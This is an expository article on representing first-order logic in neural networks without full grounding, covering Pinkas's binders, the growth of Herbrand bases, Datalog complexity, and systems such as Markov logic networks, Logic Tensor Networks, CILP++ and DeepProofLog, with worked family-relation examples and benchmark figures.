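# First-order logic in neural networks without grounding every term: binders, pointers and learned constraints

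## What does a neural network need in order to hold first-order logic?

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. A single rule can cover every parent and child who ever lived. An artificial neural network is a fixed collection of simple units, each holding a number, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, determine how the units affect one another. Researchers in neural-symbolic computing try to combine the two so that one system can both learn from examples and reason by rules.

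Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that neural networks can represent propositional logic, which deals only in whole statements that are true or false. First-order logic is harder to represent because its rules apply to any object, while a network has a limited number of units. Most systems therefore copy each rule once for every object it might concern, and the number of copies grows rapidly. From 1991 onwards, the computer scientist Gadi Pinkas and several collaborators worked on an alternative that uses a small pool of general-purpose groups of units, called binders. These point to symbols and to one another, so the network assembles only the pieces of logic it needs at the moment.

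### Two rules and a query

A small example from family life, which Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, use in their survey of the field, contains nearly all the vocabulary:

1. Parent(mother(u), u)
2. Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z) imply GrandParent(x, z)

Query: GrandParent(V, Anne)

In English: everyone's mother is a parent of theirs; a parent of a parent is a grandparent; who is a grandparent of Anne?

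Anne is a constant, the name of one object. The letters u, x, y, z and V are variables. The word "mother" is a function, which turns one name into another. Any expression that names an object is a term, so Anne, x, mother(Anne) and mother(mother(Anne)) are all terms. Parent and GrandParent are predicates. A predicate with terms in its slots, such as Parent(mother(Anne), Anne), is an atom. A term or atom is ground if it contains no variables, and a ground atom is either true or false.

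The quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists", are present but hidden. Both rules begin with a silent "for all". Rule 1 also conceals a "there exists": everyone has some mother, and the function supplies a name for her. The standard format comes from Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), where every remaining variable means "for all", so that nobody has to write the quantifiers down. Each statement then becomes a clause, an "or" of atoms and negated atoms. "If A and B then C" fails only when A and B are true and C is false, so rule 2 turns into:

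not Parent(x, y) or not Parent(y, z) or GrandParent(x, z)

Unification finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. Unifying the atom Parent(mother(u), u) from rule 1 with Parent(y, z) from rule 2 sets y to mother(u) and z to u. Both expressions then become Parent(mother(u), u), where u can still stand for any person. Parent(mother(u), u) does not unify with Parent(Anne, z), because unification compares symbols and no value of u turns mother(u) into Anne. It also does not unify with Parent(w, w), because w would have to be both u and mother(u), and no finite term contains itself.

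Resolution cancels an atom in one clause against its negation in another and joins what remains. Rule 1 consists of a single atom, so cancelling it against "not Parent(y, z)" uses it up and leaves two pieces of rule 2, with the new values filled in:

not Parent(x, mother(u)) or GrandParent(x, u)

Any parent of your mother is your grandparent. This new rule still covers everybody. Applying rule 1 again, to the mother's own mother, and setting u to Anne answers the query with V = mother(mother(Anne)). Robinson proved that a system with resolution as its only inference rule is complete for first-order logic.

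This small derivation contains most of what is hard for a network. The variable x must have the same value wherever it occurs in a clause. The proof uses rule 1 twice, with a different value of u each time, and one mother term is nested inside another.

### One unit per proposition

A threshold unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level. With two inputs of weight 1, it computes "and" if the threshold is 2 and "or" if the threshold is 1. A negative weight gives "not". *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* (Bader and Hitzler, 2005) traces how researchers built rule systems from these units. In a 1994 design by Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke, every atom has one unit in the input layer and one in the output layer, and every rule has a hidden unit between them that acts as an "and". The output feeds back into the input, and for suitable sets of rules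 the network settles into a state that gives each atom its correct truth value.

A ground copy of rule 2 fits this scheme. One input unit stands for Parent(mother(mother(Anne)), mother(Anne)) and another for Parent(mother(Anne), Anne). When both are on, a hidden unit fires and switches on the output unit for GrandParent(mother(mother(Anne)), Anne). But these units only handle the rule for Anne. Adding Bob requires new atom units and another hidden unit, although the rule has not changed. Even with Anne as the only constant, there are infinitely many ground terms, because "mother" applies to its own results. As Bader and Hitzler point out, one neuron per ground atom would require an infinite network.

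An on-off unit can't represent the variable x, because such a unit stands for something true or false, and x is neither. The variable is a blank, and whatever fills it must also fill every other place where x occurs. Nested terms also need more than one unit per symbol. Switching on the units for "mother" and "Anne" doesn't show whether the term is mother(Anne) or mother(mother(Anne)), or even whether the two symbols belong to a single term.

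A finite network of on-off units can't have a separate state for each of infinitely many terms. Ten units, for example, have only 1,024 joint states. An ordinary computer also has finite memory, but it can run theorem provers because it builds terms when it needs them. The one-unit-per-atom design can't build anything on demand.

Gunn and Windridge, in *Revisiting direct neuralisation of first-order logic*, want to keep general rules even when the list of objects is short and fixed. They grant that over a finite stock of symbols, a "for all" clause is equivalent to a finite number of propositional copies. (That holds only in a language without functions, since "mother" by itself generates endless terms.) But people can read a general rule, and if a system is to adjust its rules from data, a single rule can pool evidence that may be spread very thinly across a thousand unconnected copies.

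### The complaints of 1988

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave this weakness a name. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a short commentary published in 1988, McCarthy (1987) complained of a "unary or even propositional fixation" in neural-network research, then called connectionism. A unary predicate has one slot. McCarthy's example was a network by David Rumelhart and colleagues that classified rooms from features such as whether the room contained a stove. Every input concerned the same room, so each feature amounted to a plain proposition. McCarthy then imagined that the system had to recognise a butler's pantry by its position between the kitchen and the dining room. This is a relation among three rooms, and McCarthy wrote that none of the old network might be reusable for the new task.

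McCarthy wanted "elaboration tolerance", the ability of a representation to take in new phenomena without being rebuilt. His other example was NETtalk, a network that turned written English into speech using 20,000 trained weights. An English speaker who is told that the letter Q in Chinese names sounds like "ch" can use the fact at once, which can hardly involve instantly adjusting thousands of connections. McCarthy raised these as challenges and did not claim they were impossible to meet.

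Later writers made the complaint more precise and changed it slightly. For Gunn and Windridge, propositional fixation means that a finite network can represent only a finite number of ground atoms. McCarthy's house has a finite number of rooms, so a network could have one unit for every statement of the form "room 3 lies between rooms 1 and 2", but each new relation would still require new wiring. A proposed solution therefore has to accommodate new relations without rewiring, as well as cope with large domains.

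In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a deeper objection, based on two conditions for a model of thought. First, complex representations must have meaningful parts, and the meaning of the whole must depend on those parts and their arrangement. Second, the processes that transform representations must respond to that structure.

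Their illustration compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". In the symbolic machine, whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on a tape, the machine writes P. Because the symbolic machine works on the form of the expression, it can also infer "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". The network cannot, and swapping its labels would not change how activation flows. Similarly, a unit that an engineer has labelled GrandParent(mother(mother(Anne)), Anne) has no part that stands for Anne. The network in the illustration is a caricature of a real model, a connectionist theorem prover by Dana Ballard.

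Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network can do logic by implementing a symbolic machine, much as transistors do. They doubted only that this would give connectionism its own theory of thought, which is no objection to building such networks. More relevant to binders, they contrasted symbolic machines with systems driven by mechanisms, such as energy minimisation, that they considered insensitive to the structure of representations. Pinkas's networks use energy minimisation. As they run, they lower their energy, a number computed from the network's state. To meet the objection, that energy has to depend on which symbol fills which slot.

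### Jackendoff's four challenges

In a 2002 book on the foundations of language, the linguist Ray Jackendoff divided the difficulty into four challenges for neuroscience. All four concern binding, the temporary link between a role or variable and whatever fills it, and all arise in the grandparent proof.

One challenge is the amount of binding. Van der Velde and de Kamps, in *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition* (2006), give the example of "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", which activate the same words in different roles. A network can't rely on a dedicated neuron for each sentence to tell them apart, because an average English-speaking 17-year-old knows more than 60,000 words, enough for about 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words or fewer, most of which nobody has ever heard. Even for a sentence as short as "The little star's beside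 a big star", Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2004), counted roughly 130 tokens and 160 relations in Jackendoff's analysis, and a listener has to put them together in the time it takes to understand the sentence.

That sentence also illustrates what Jackendoff called the problem of 2. The word "star" occurs twice, and if both occurrences activate the same neurons, nothing keeps the little star apart from the big one. The grandparent proof has the same trouble with Parent. It needs these two facts at once:

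Parent(mother(mother(Anne)), mother(Anne))

Parent(mother(Anne), Anne)

Suppose the network has one unit each for Parent, mother and Anne. Either fact alone switches on all three units, and so do both together. Adding units that record who fills each slot does not help, because Anne's mother fills the second slot of one fact and the first slot of the other. The combined pattern therefore also fits Parent(mother(Anne), mother(Anne)), in which Anne's mother is her own parent.

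A second set of units for Parent would keep the facts separate, but van der Velde and de Kamps explain why simply duplicating units is a poor solution. If "cat" in "cat chases mouse" and "cat" in "dog bites cat" are different neural structures, the network holds facts about two kinds of animal. Similarly, a rule stored for one copy of Parent would not apply to the other. The network needs several instances that all count as the same predicate. Binders are an attempt to provide them, since any number of binders can point to one symbol.

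To handle variables, a network must be able to apply a rule to cases nobody has listed. One such rule is that if x gives y the object z, then y owns z. A child who learns this from particular gifts and people can then work out that Harry owns the broom Dumbledore gave him, even though a list of past examples would not include it.

Jackendoff's remaining challenge concerns two kinds of memory. In a neural network, working memory is the current activity of the units, and long-term memory is the connection weights. The weights may store Rule 2 for years, but to use it in a proof, the network has to represent it in activity with its variables filled. A rule heard for the first time has to be transferred from activity to the weights. Gayler notes that people do this with language after a single exposure, whereas networks usually change their weights gradually. McCarthy's letter Q is an example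 of the same problem.

Van der Velde and de Kamps argue that because the challenges overlap, a solution must meet all of them together. For example, the second use of rule 1 needs both a variable and a second instance of Parent. In a 2017 survey, Besold and colleagues wrote that earlier systems had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's demands only in part, and that none had the full expressive power of first-order logic. They also wrote that binders address most of Jackendoff's list. Pinkas co-wrote the survey, so the claim about binders is partly his assessment of his own design.

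### Checking models or building a proof

A network that could bind would still need a procedure for answering the query, and logic offers two.

The model-checking procedure works on assignments of true or false to the ground atoms. An assignment that makes every ground copy of every clause true is a model of the knowledge base, and an answer follows if it is true in every model. This suits a network with one unit per atom, because each state of the units is an assignment. According to Besold and colleagues, most neural systems for first-order logic have taken this approach. The drawback is that the knowledge base has to be ground. With three people and no functions, Parent and GrandParent already yield 18 atoms and 262,144 assignments. The number of assignments grows exponentially in larger cases, unless the designer restricts the language, for example by banning functions and "there exists".

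The alternative is to build a proof, either by applying inference steps to the clauses until the answer appears or by adding the denial of the query and deriving a contradiction. Variables can stay in the clauses during the proof. Robinson explains that earlier theorem provers generated ground terms in levels, starting with the constants and then functions of constants, and tested each batch for a contradiction. This works well for Anne, since the proof needs only Anne, mother(Anne) and mother(mother(Anne)). With richer vocabularies, the levels grew so fast that some quite simple problems were out of reach. Yet whenever a person could construct a refutation, a fairly small set of terms was enough, provided someone knew which terms to choose. In one earlier program, the mathematician at the machine chose them. Resolution comes close to automating this choice, because unification finds terms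 as the proof needs them. Robinson also proved that any clause reachable by filling in ground terms and then resolving is reachable by resolving first and filling in the terms afterwards.

A proof also explains its answer. But nobody can say in advance how long a proof will be, and without a limit on length the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm settles every case. A finite network has to work with a maximum proof length, L. If it finds no proof within L steps, the query may be unprovable or may have a longer proof. Pinkas accepted this limit in *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks* (1991). Many of the units in his network stand for statements about the proof itself, such as "line 1 comes from resolving lines 2 and 3". The number of units depends on L, the size of the knowledge base and the number of symbols in it, but not on how many ground terms those symbols could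 generate.

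## How fast does the number of ground propositions grow?

Unlike Pinkas's 1991 network, most designs grow with the number of ground terms in the language. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly all neural-symbolic models still define the meaning of their logic through propositions. Depending on the language, the number of propositions may be manageable, too large for any computer, or infinite.

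### Counting atoms and clauses

The Herbrand universe of a language is the set of all its ground terms. The Herbrand base is the set of all ground atoms formed by applying the language's predicates to those terms. Both are named after the logician Jacques Herbrand, who published the theorem behind them in 1930. Robinson adds a constant to any set of clauses that has none, so the universe is never empty.

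With three people and no functions, the family example has a Herbrand universe of three members, and its Herbrand base is the 18 atoms counted earlier.

Let c be the number of constants in a language without functions. A predicate with a slots has c choices for each slot, so it has c^a ground atoms. Likewise, a rule with v different variables has c^v ground clauses. A variable counts once however often it occurs, because it must take the same value throughout the rule. The grandparent rule has six slots but only three variables, so with three people it has 3³ = 27 ground clauses, not 3⁶ = 729.

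Some papers use these names differently. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (Castellano, Gori and colleagues, 2025) uses "Herbrand base" in the usual way but calls the set of all ground formulas the "Herbrand universe". For three people and the grandparent rule, this set has 27 members, while the standard Herbrand universe has three.

The numbers become awkward at about the size of a village. Besold and colleagues consider a social network of 1,000 people and the rule that friends of friends are friends:

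Friends(x, y) and Friends(y, z) imply Friends(x, z)

Among 1,000 people there are 1,000² = 1 million possible friendships and 1,000³ = 1 billion ground copies of the rule. These totals include cases that repeat a name, such as Anne's friendship with herself, but excluding them still leaves 997 million copies. One newcomer adds 2,001 possible friendships and just over 3 million copies. If a program stores each copy as three four-byte numbers, the copies take up 12 gigabytes, which many computers can hold. For 10,000 people, they take up 12 terabytes.

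Most of those clauses are trivially satisfied. If Anne and Bob are not friends, for example, the 1,000 copies that begin with their friendship are true whoever z is. Singla and Domingos, in *Memory-Efficient Inference in Relational Domains*, write that typically only a small fraction of ground atoms are true and most ground clauses are trivially satisfied. A program that writes out the full grounding still needs memory for every clause.

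FB15k-237, one of the datasets that Castellano and colleagues use, has 14,505 entities, 237 two-slot relations and 310,079 recorded facts. Its Herbrand base therefore has about 50 billion atoms, and fewer than one in 160,000 of them is a recorded fact. A single rule with three variables has about 3 trillion ground copies, and the experiments used 500 rules.

Even much slower growth could be too fast. *Efficient Inference and Learning in a Large Knowledge Base*, a 2014 paper, discusses Markov logic networks, which attach weights to first-order rules and use one node for every ground atom. It argues that a grounding only as large as the database would already be impractical for real problems. A larger grounding may also harm learning. Castellano and colleagues cite a theoretical result for graph neural networks, which pass messages between linked nodes. The result implies an upper limit on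 the error on unseen cases, and this limit rises in proportion to the number of nodes. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that a larger network will do worse.

### Where "exponential" is the right word

Derkinderen and colleagues write that grounding can produce an exponential number of formulas. The number of copies of a rule, c^v, is exponential in the number of variables v, because each extra variable multiplies the count by c. For a fixed rule, the count is polynomial in the number of constants c, so doubling the number of people multiplies the copies of a three-variable rule by eight. Likewise, the number of ground atoms is exponential in the number of slots and polynomial in the number of constants.

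With 1,000 people, the grandparent rule has a billion copies. A rule that defines a great-grandparent as a parent of a parent of a parent needs a fourth variable, so it has a trillion. Rewriting the rule sometimes removes the extra variable. Defining a great-grandparent as a grandparent of a parent takes only three variables, which reduces the count to a billion.

Variables in a rule can range over different sets of objects. Derkinderen and colleagues give the example of a system that adds two handwritten digits. Its rule has one variable for each digit and one for the sum, which can be anything from 0 to 18. Full grounding produces 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 copies of the rule, but each pair of digits has only one correct sum, so 1,800 of the copies contain false arithmetic. A proof that the digits add up to 4 needs only five copies, from 0 + 4 to 4 + 0.

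The truth assignments multiply faster still: a million possible friendships allow 2^1,000,000 of them, a number with 301,030 digits.

Complexity theory makes the same distinction between a growing database and growing rules. The standard results concern Datalog, a language of if-then rules without functions. *Complexity and expressive power of logic programming* (Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, 2001) surveys the wider field. Krötzsch's lecture notes, *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog* (2016), derive the upper limits directly from grounding. If no rule has more than v variables, the number of ground rules is at most the size of the program times c^v. An algorithm from 1984 then finds all the consequences in time proportional to the size of the ground program, so the exponential growth comes from making ground copies of the rules.

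Data complexity measures how the work of answering a query grows with the database when the rules stay fixed. For Datalog it is P-complete, which means that query answering is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Combined complexity also counts growth in the rules. It is ExpTime-complete for Datalog, which means that the problem is among the hardest solvable in exponential time.

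To prove the second result, Krötzsch writes a Datalog program that simulates a computer running for exponentially many steps. The program numbers the steps in binary, with one digit in each slot of a predicate. Using the constants 0 and 1, a predicate with 20 slots can label 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps. Three short rules extend the successor relation, which pairs each number with the next, from numbers of one length to numbers one digit longer. A small set of rules can therefore describe an exponentially long computation, even when the database is empty.

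The proof relies on predicates with any number of slots, so it does not apply to knowledge bases that use only two-slot relations such as Parent. The number of ground atoms in these knowledge bases stays polynomial, but their rules can still have many variables and therefore exponentially many ground copies.

The ExpTime result is about the problem itself, so it holds for every method of solving it, including methods that never ground anything. A method that avoids grounding therefore can't be fast on all Datalog programs, but it can still save a great deal of work when a query depends on only a few of the possible copies, as in the digit example.

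### Functions make the supply of terms infinite

All these formulas assume a language without functions. A function such as "mother" makes the number of terms infinite, and Besold and colleagues point out that a single fact p(X), which holds for every X, then produces infinitely many ground atoms in one step of inference. In *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) consider propositionalisation efficient and well suited to neural networks, but they list the infinite number of terms as a serious disadvantage, along with the many irrelevant clauses that propositionalisation seems to generate.

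A common remedy is to limit the depth of terms, which is how many levels of functions are nested inside one another. Constants have depth 0, mother(Anne) has depth 1, and mother(mother(Anne)) has depth 2. Let T(d) be the number of ground terms of depth d or less. How fast T(d) grows depends on the functions.

With one function of one slot, each level adds one term per constant, so T(d) = c(d + 1). This is the mildest case, so the grandparent example looks easier than most. With a second one-slot function, "father", the number of new terms doubles at each level, as the number of ancestors does with each generation.

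A two-slot function is far worse. Suppose the constants are 0 and 1 and the function is plus(x, y). Any term of depth d + 1 or less is either one of the two constants or plus(s, t), where s and t can each be any term of depth d or less. Therefore:

T(d + 1) = 2 + T(d)²

| Depth limit | Anne, with "mother" | Anne, with "mother" and "father" | 0 and 1, with "plus" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
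| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 38 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 1,446 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 2,090,918 |

The next entry in the last column is about 4.4 trillion. Each level roughly doubles the number of digits, so the growth is doubly exponential in depth. Most of the terms are redundant in ordinary arithmetic, since the 2,090,918 terms at depth 4 name only the 17 numbers from 0 to 16. But the Herbrand universe consists of expressions, so it contains both plus(0, 1) and plus(1, 0). A program can merge them only if it has extra information about addition.

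At depth 3, a two-slot predicate has about 2.1 million ground atoms, and a three-variable rule has about 3 billion ground copies. At depth 4, the same rule has about 9 × 10¹⁸ ground copies.

### A finite part is always enough for a refutation

Herbrand's theorem makes grounding useful even when it produces infinitely many clauses. In the form Robinson uses, the theorem states that a finite set of clauses is contradictory if and only if some finite set of its ground instances is contradictory.

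To find Anne's grandparent by refutation, a program adds the denial "not GrandParent(V, Anne)", and four ground clauses are then enough:

1. Parent(mother(Anne), Anne)
2. Parent(mother(mother(Anne)), mother(Anne))
3. not Parent(mother(mother(Anne)), mother(Anne)) or not Parent(mother(Anne), Anne) or GrandParent(mother(mother(Anne)), Anne)
4. not GrandParent(mother(mother(Anne)), Anne)

Clauses 1, 2 and 4 rule out all three alternatives in clause 3, so no truth assignment satisfies all four. Substituting every term of depth 2 or less would have produced 33 ground clauses: three copies of the first rule, 27 of the second and three of the denial.

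Robinson gives an example in which the gap is astronomical. It has two clauses, each consisting of a single atom or negated atom, and one resolution step produces the contradiction. Six ground terms are enough for the refutation, but one of them is nested five functions deep. A program that grounds level by level would first have to reach depth 5, where Robinson estimated about 10⁶⁴ terms and 10²⁵⁶ ground clauses. The estimate is somewhat low. The example has two functions of one slot, two of two slots and one of three, and Robinson's definition supplies one constant, so the recurrence is:

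T(d + 1) = 1 + 2T(d) + 2T(d)² + T(d)³

Starting from one term, this gives 6, 301 and 27,452,706, and passes 10⁶⁶ at depth 5.

Herbrand's theorem guarantees that a contradictory set of first-order clauses has a finite contradictory set of ground instances, but it doesn't bound the depth of their terms. No general formula can give that depth, because a program could then ground everything to that depth and check the finite result, which would settle a problem that Alonzo Church proved undecidable. Grounding level by level will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, given enough time and memory, but it may never stop if there is none.

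Resolution can also run forever. Robinson gives an example from arithmetic with two clauses: 0 is a number, and if x is a number then so is its successor. The clauses are consistent, but resolving them produces the statement that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, without end. Robinson found a test that handles this case by deleting any clause containing an atom or negated atom that nothing in the other clauses can cancel. Here it soon deletes both clauses, which shows that they are consistent. By Church's theorem, no collection of such tests can cover every case, so anyone who grounds clauses into a fixed network has to limit the depth of terms, much as Pinkas limited the length of proofs.

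## How do other systems limit or avoid full grounding?

Limiting term depth makes the number of ground clauses finite, but there can still be trillions of them. Some systems write out every ground clause because that is simple and loses nothing within the limit. Others try to leave most of them out. Binders have to be judged against both kinds of system.

### Writing out every copy

Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced Markov logic networks in 2006. Each rule carries a weight, and the probability of a world, meaning one truth assignment to the ground atoms, is:

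P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of rule 1, n₁ is the number of its ground copies that are true in that world, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the rule that friends of friends are friends has weight 1.5, a world that breaks one copy is about 4.5 times less likely than a world that breaks none and satisfies the other rules equally well. Rules can therefore have exceptions. All the copies share one weight, so a program can learn that weight from all the copies together, which was one of Gunn and Windridge's reasons for keeping general rules.

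The ground copies of the clauses make the network large, because it links any two ground atoms that occur in the same copy. Singla and Domingos reduced memory use with a program called LazySAT, which assumes that most atoms are false and loads a clause only when changing an atom could violate it. LazySAT found the same solutions as a solver that held every clause, using far less memory. But it looks for a single most probable world, so it doesn't give the probability of each fact.

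Logic Tensor Networks, which Samy Badreddine and colleagues described in full in 2022, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Each constant has a vector, a list of numbers, and each predicate is a small neural network that takes vectors and returns a degree of truth. Arithmetic replaces the connectives. One common choice multiplies degrees for "and", and gives "if A then C" the value 1 − A + A × C. If the two Parent atoms in a copy of the grandparent rule have degrees 0.9 and 0.8, and the GrandParent atom has 0.5, then the condition has degree 0.72 and the copy has 0.64. "For all" becomes a kind of average over the copies, and training adjusts the vectors and networks to raise it. (In this literature, "grounding" usually means giving symbols their vectors, which is a different sense of the word.)

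Because a predicate is now a network, it can compute a truth value for a new person from that person's vector, without a stored truth value for every pair. Checking a three-variable rule on c people still takes c³ evaluations. Training on random samples reduces the computation per step, but makes the degree of truth only an estimate. Castellano and colleagues classify both Markov logic networks and Logic Tensor Networks as systems that use full grounding.

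Fast hardware can make full grounding practical up to a certain size. Tensor logic stores a relation such as Parent as a table of numbers with a row and a column for each person, and finds grandparents by multiplying the table by itself. For c people, ordinary matrix multiplication takes c³ multiplications, one for each ground copy of the grandparent rule. With a million entities, a full table for one relation has a trillion cells. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) reports experiments on FB15k-237 and concludes that graphs with millions of entities need sparse tables and approximation.

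DeepLog, by Derkinderen and colleagues, makes grounding a standard stage. A user writes general rules in a modelling language. A translator turns them into a neural extension of ground first-order logic, and a compiler turns that into a circuit of simple operations that can run on a graphics processor. In one example, an alarm should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the chance of a burglary from video, and another estimates the chance of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. If the estimates are 0.3 and 0.1, adding the probabilities of the three truth assignments that make the "or" true gives 0.37. A fuzzy system that takes the larger value for "or" gives 0.3. Both calculations start from the same ground formula, so DeepLog can imitate many neural-symbolic systems by changing only the arithmetic.

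When a system has to ground its rules depends on how it uses them. If a rule is only a penalty during training, the trained network can answer without grounding anything, but its answers may break the rule. If the rule is part of the network, the answers have to follow it, but the network needs the relevant ground formula for every query.

### Turning clauses into features

CILP++, which Manoel França, Gerson Zaverucha and Artur d'Avila Garcez presented in 2014, also relies on propositionalisation, but in another sense of the word. Its task is to learn a relation from examples. Suppose one example is GrandParent(Carol, Anne). The program collects the facts connected with Carol and Anne, up to a set limit, and replaces the names with variables:

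Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z) and Female(x) imply GrandParent(x, z)

The result is a bottom clause, the most specific clause within the limit that covers the example. Every atom to the left of "imply" becomes a true/false feature. An example has the feature Parent(x, y) if its bottom clause contains that atom. Each example thus becomes a row of ones and zeros that an ordinary neural network can learn from.

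Full grounding would create a separate proposition for each pair of people. CILP++ has one feature Parent(x, y) however many people the database covers, because x and y stand for different people in different rows. It does enumerate the examples and the atoms in their bottom clauses. On seven data sets, França and colleagues found that CILP++ was comparable in accuracy to Aleph, a standard program for learning logical rules, and generally faster. In preliminary tests, they could also drop more than 90% of the features with little loss of accuracy.

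This approach saves work by fixing the variable bindings before the network receives any input. The network treats Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, z) as two unrelated columns and has no record that they share y. If the program gives the person in the middle a different variable name in another example, the same family pattern appears in different columns. The network can classify Carol and Anne, but it can't construct mother(mother(Anne)) or carry the value of y through a proof.

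### Grounding only what a query can use

Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for rules whose conclusion matches it. Each condition of such a rule is either a recorded fact or a new goal to prove. Castellano and colleagues put two limits on this search and showed that several existing systems correspond to particular settings of these limits.

Suppose the query is whether Spain is in Europe, and the rule is that if x borders y and y is in z, then x is in z. Setting y to France gives a ground copy of the rule with two conditions: Spain borders France, and France is in Europe. The width, w, is the maximum number of conditions in a ground copy that may be missing from the database. Both must be present if w = 0, but if w = 1, the database may lack the fact that France is in Europe, and the program then tries to prove it, perhaps through Italy. The depth, d, limits how many such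 steps can be chained. The program immediately discards any copy with more than w missing conditions, regardless of the remaining depth.

If some conditions are still unproved at the end, the program can discard the proof or keep it and use a neural network to estimate how likely the missing facts are.

| Setting | Copies it keeps | Systems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0, d = 1 | Those whose conditions are all recorded facts | RNNLogic, ExpressGNN |
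| w unlimited, d fixed | Those in any proof up to a set depth | Many logic programs |
| w and d unlimited | Those in any proof | DeepProbLog |
| w unlimited, d = 1, unproved conditions allowed | All of them | Markov logic networks, Logic Tensor Networks |

Raising w or d never makes a provable fact unprovable, but it can make the network much larger. For a rule that forms a chain, as the grandparent rule does, let v be the number of variables and b the number of conditions. The size of the network then grows no faster than:

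c^(min(w, v − 2) × d) × w^(d − 1) × b

The query fixes the two ends of the chain, which leaves v − 2 variables open. For a rule shaped like the grandparent rule, with w = 1 and the 14,505 entities of FB15k-237, the expression comes to about 29,000 at depth 1 and 420 million at depth 2. Real networks are usually much smaller, because one condition must match a known fact, which restricts y to known neighbours. But depth multiplies the exponent, so long proofs still take a lot of computation.

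Castellano and colleagues tested the settings on knowledge graphs, which are collections of two-slot facts. They hid some facts and had each model rank the possible answers. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The baseline, ComplEx, scores facts from learned vectors without rules. They then added one of three reasoning models. SBR applies the rules with fixed fuzzy arithmetic, R2N learns its own way of combining conditions, and DCR learns which conditions matter.

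The smallest data set, Countries, has 272 entities. In one version, Castellano and colleagues removed facts so that the queries needed one, two or three steps of reasoning. On the three-step queries, only depth 3 gave high scores with all the models. Full grounding was feasible on the standard Countries tasks, but on average it improved on the baseline less than selective grounding did. Castellano and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant atoms, so leaving copies out may improve accuracy as well as save time.

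Kinship has 104 people, 28,356 facts and 48 rules. WN18RR, which links word meanings, has 40,943 entities, 93,003 facts and 17 rules. Full grounding was infeasible on both. ComplEx alone scored 85.9 on Kinship and 42.7 on WN18RR, on a scale of 0 to 100, and trained in under 20 minutes each time. With rules, the results were:

| Data set | Model | Score at w = 0, d = 1 | Score at w = 1, d = 2 | Training hours, d = 1 | Training hours, d = 2 |
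|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kinship | DCR | 90.1 | 90.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Kinship | R2N | 94.0 | 91.8 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| Kinship | SBR | 86.9 | 87.7 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| WN18RR | DCR | 44.2 | 45.6 | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| WN18RR | R2N | 44.2 | 44.1 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| WN18RR | SBR | 44.0 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 18.8 |

Rules clearly help here, but the second step of reasoning helps much less. It raised three scores, lowered two and left one unchanged, and in five of the six cases it at least roughly tripled the training time. Castellano and colleagues conclude that the choice of grounding often matters as much as the choice of model. The WN18RR results fit that conclusion, since the three models are almost level at depth 1, but on Kinship the models differ by up to seven points and the extra depth changes no score by more than 2.2. The smallest differences may be noise, because they averaged over five runs only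 for Countries. On FB15k-237 they could run only w = 0 and d = 1, which still raised the score from 25.9 to 34.7 with R2N.

These limits are the same for every query. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network to choose each step of the proof. Each step starts from a list of atoms still to prove. Logic determines which lists could come next, and the network assigns each a probability. The network receives a reward of 1 for proving a true query and −1 for proving a false one, which can happen when the rules are imperfect. It can also end a proof attempt early.

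On the test set of Family, a collection of family relationships, the earlier method created 18,071 ground copies at depth 1, 45,466 at depth 2 and 181,095 at depth 3. DeepProofLog needed 12,334 ground evaluations. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.986, against 0.985 for R2N with selective grounding and 0.968 for RotatE, the vector model on which both built. On WN18RR, DeepProofLog scored 0.834 and RotatE 0.833. These scores are much higher than those in the table because each correct answer was ranked against only 200 random alternatives and RotatE was a stronger starting point. The learned search therefore greatly reduces grounding without losing accuracy, but it improves accuracy only slightly.

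A prover that lets a network choose its steps loses the guarantee that comes with exhaustive search, since the network may never try the steps that lead to a proof. Its probabilities describe how likely it is to prove a fact, whereas a Markov logic network gives the probability that the fact is true.

### The bottleneck in purely symbolic programs

Answer set programming, a form of logic programming for search problems, normally grounds all the rules and then looks for a solution. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (Semmelrock and Friedrich, 2026) measures how well this approach scales on a simplified industrial task from Siemens. The program must put things into cabinets and cabinets into rooms, without overfilling them or mixing different people's belongings. The things represent electronic modules, and a real system may have 30,000 of them.

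Within one hour, the standard programs handled at most 400 things. One constraint causes much of the trouble. If one thing has a lower number than another, it can't go in a higher-numbered cabinet than the other. This constraint has four variables, two for cabinets and two for things. It has about 250 million relevant ground copies with 400 things and 80 cabinets, and about 8 × 10¹⁵ with 30,000 things and 6,000 cabinets. Extrapolating from their measurements, Semmelrock and Friedrich predicted that full grounding at the larger size would take more than 5 exabytes of memory and 10,000 years.

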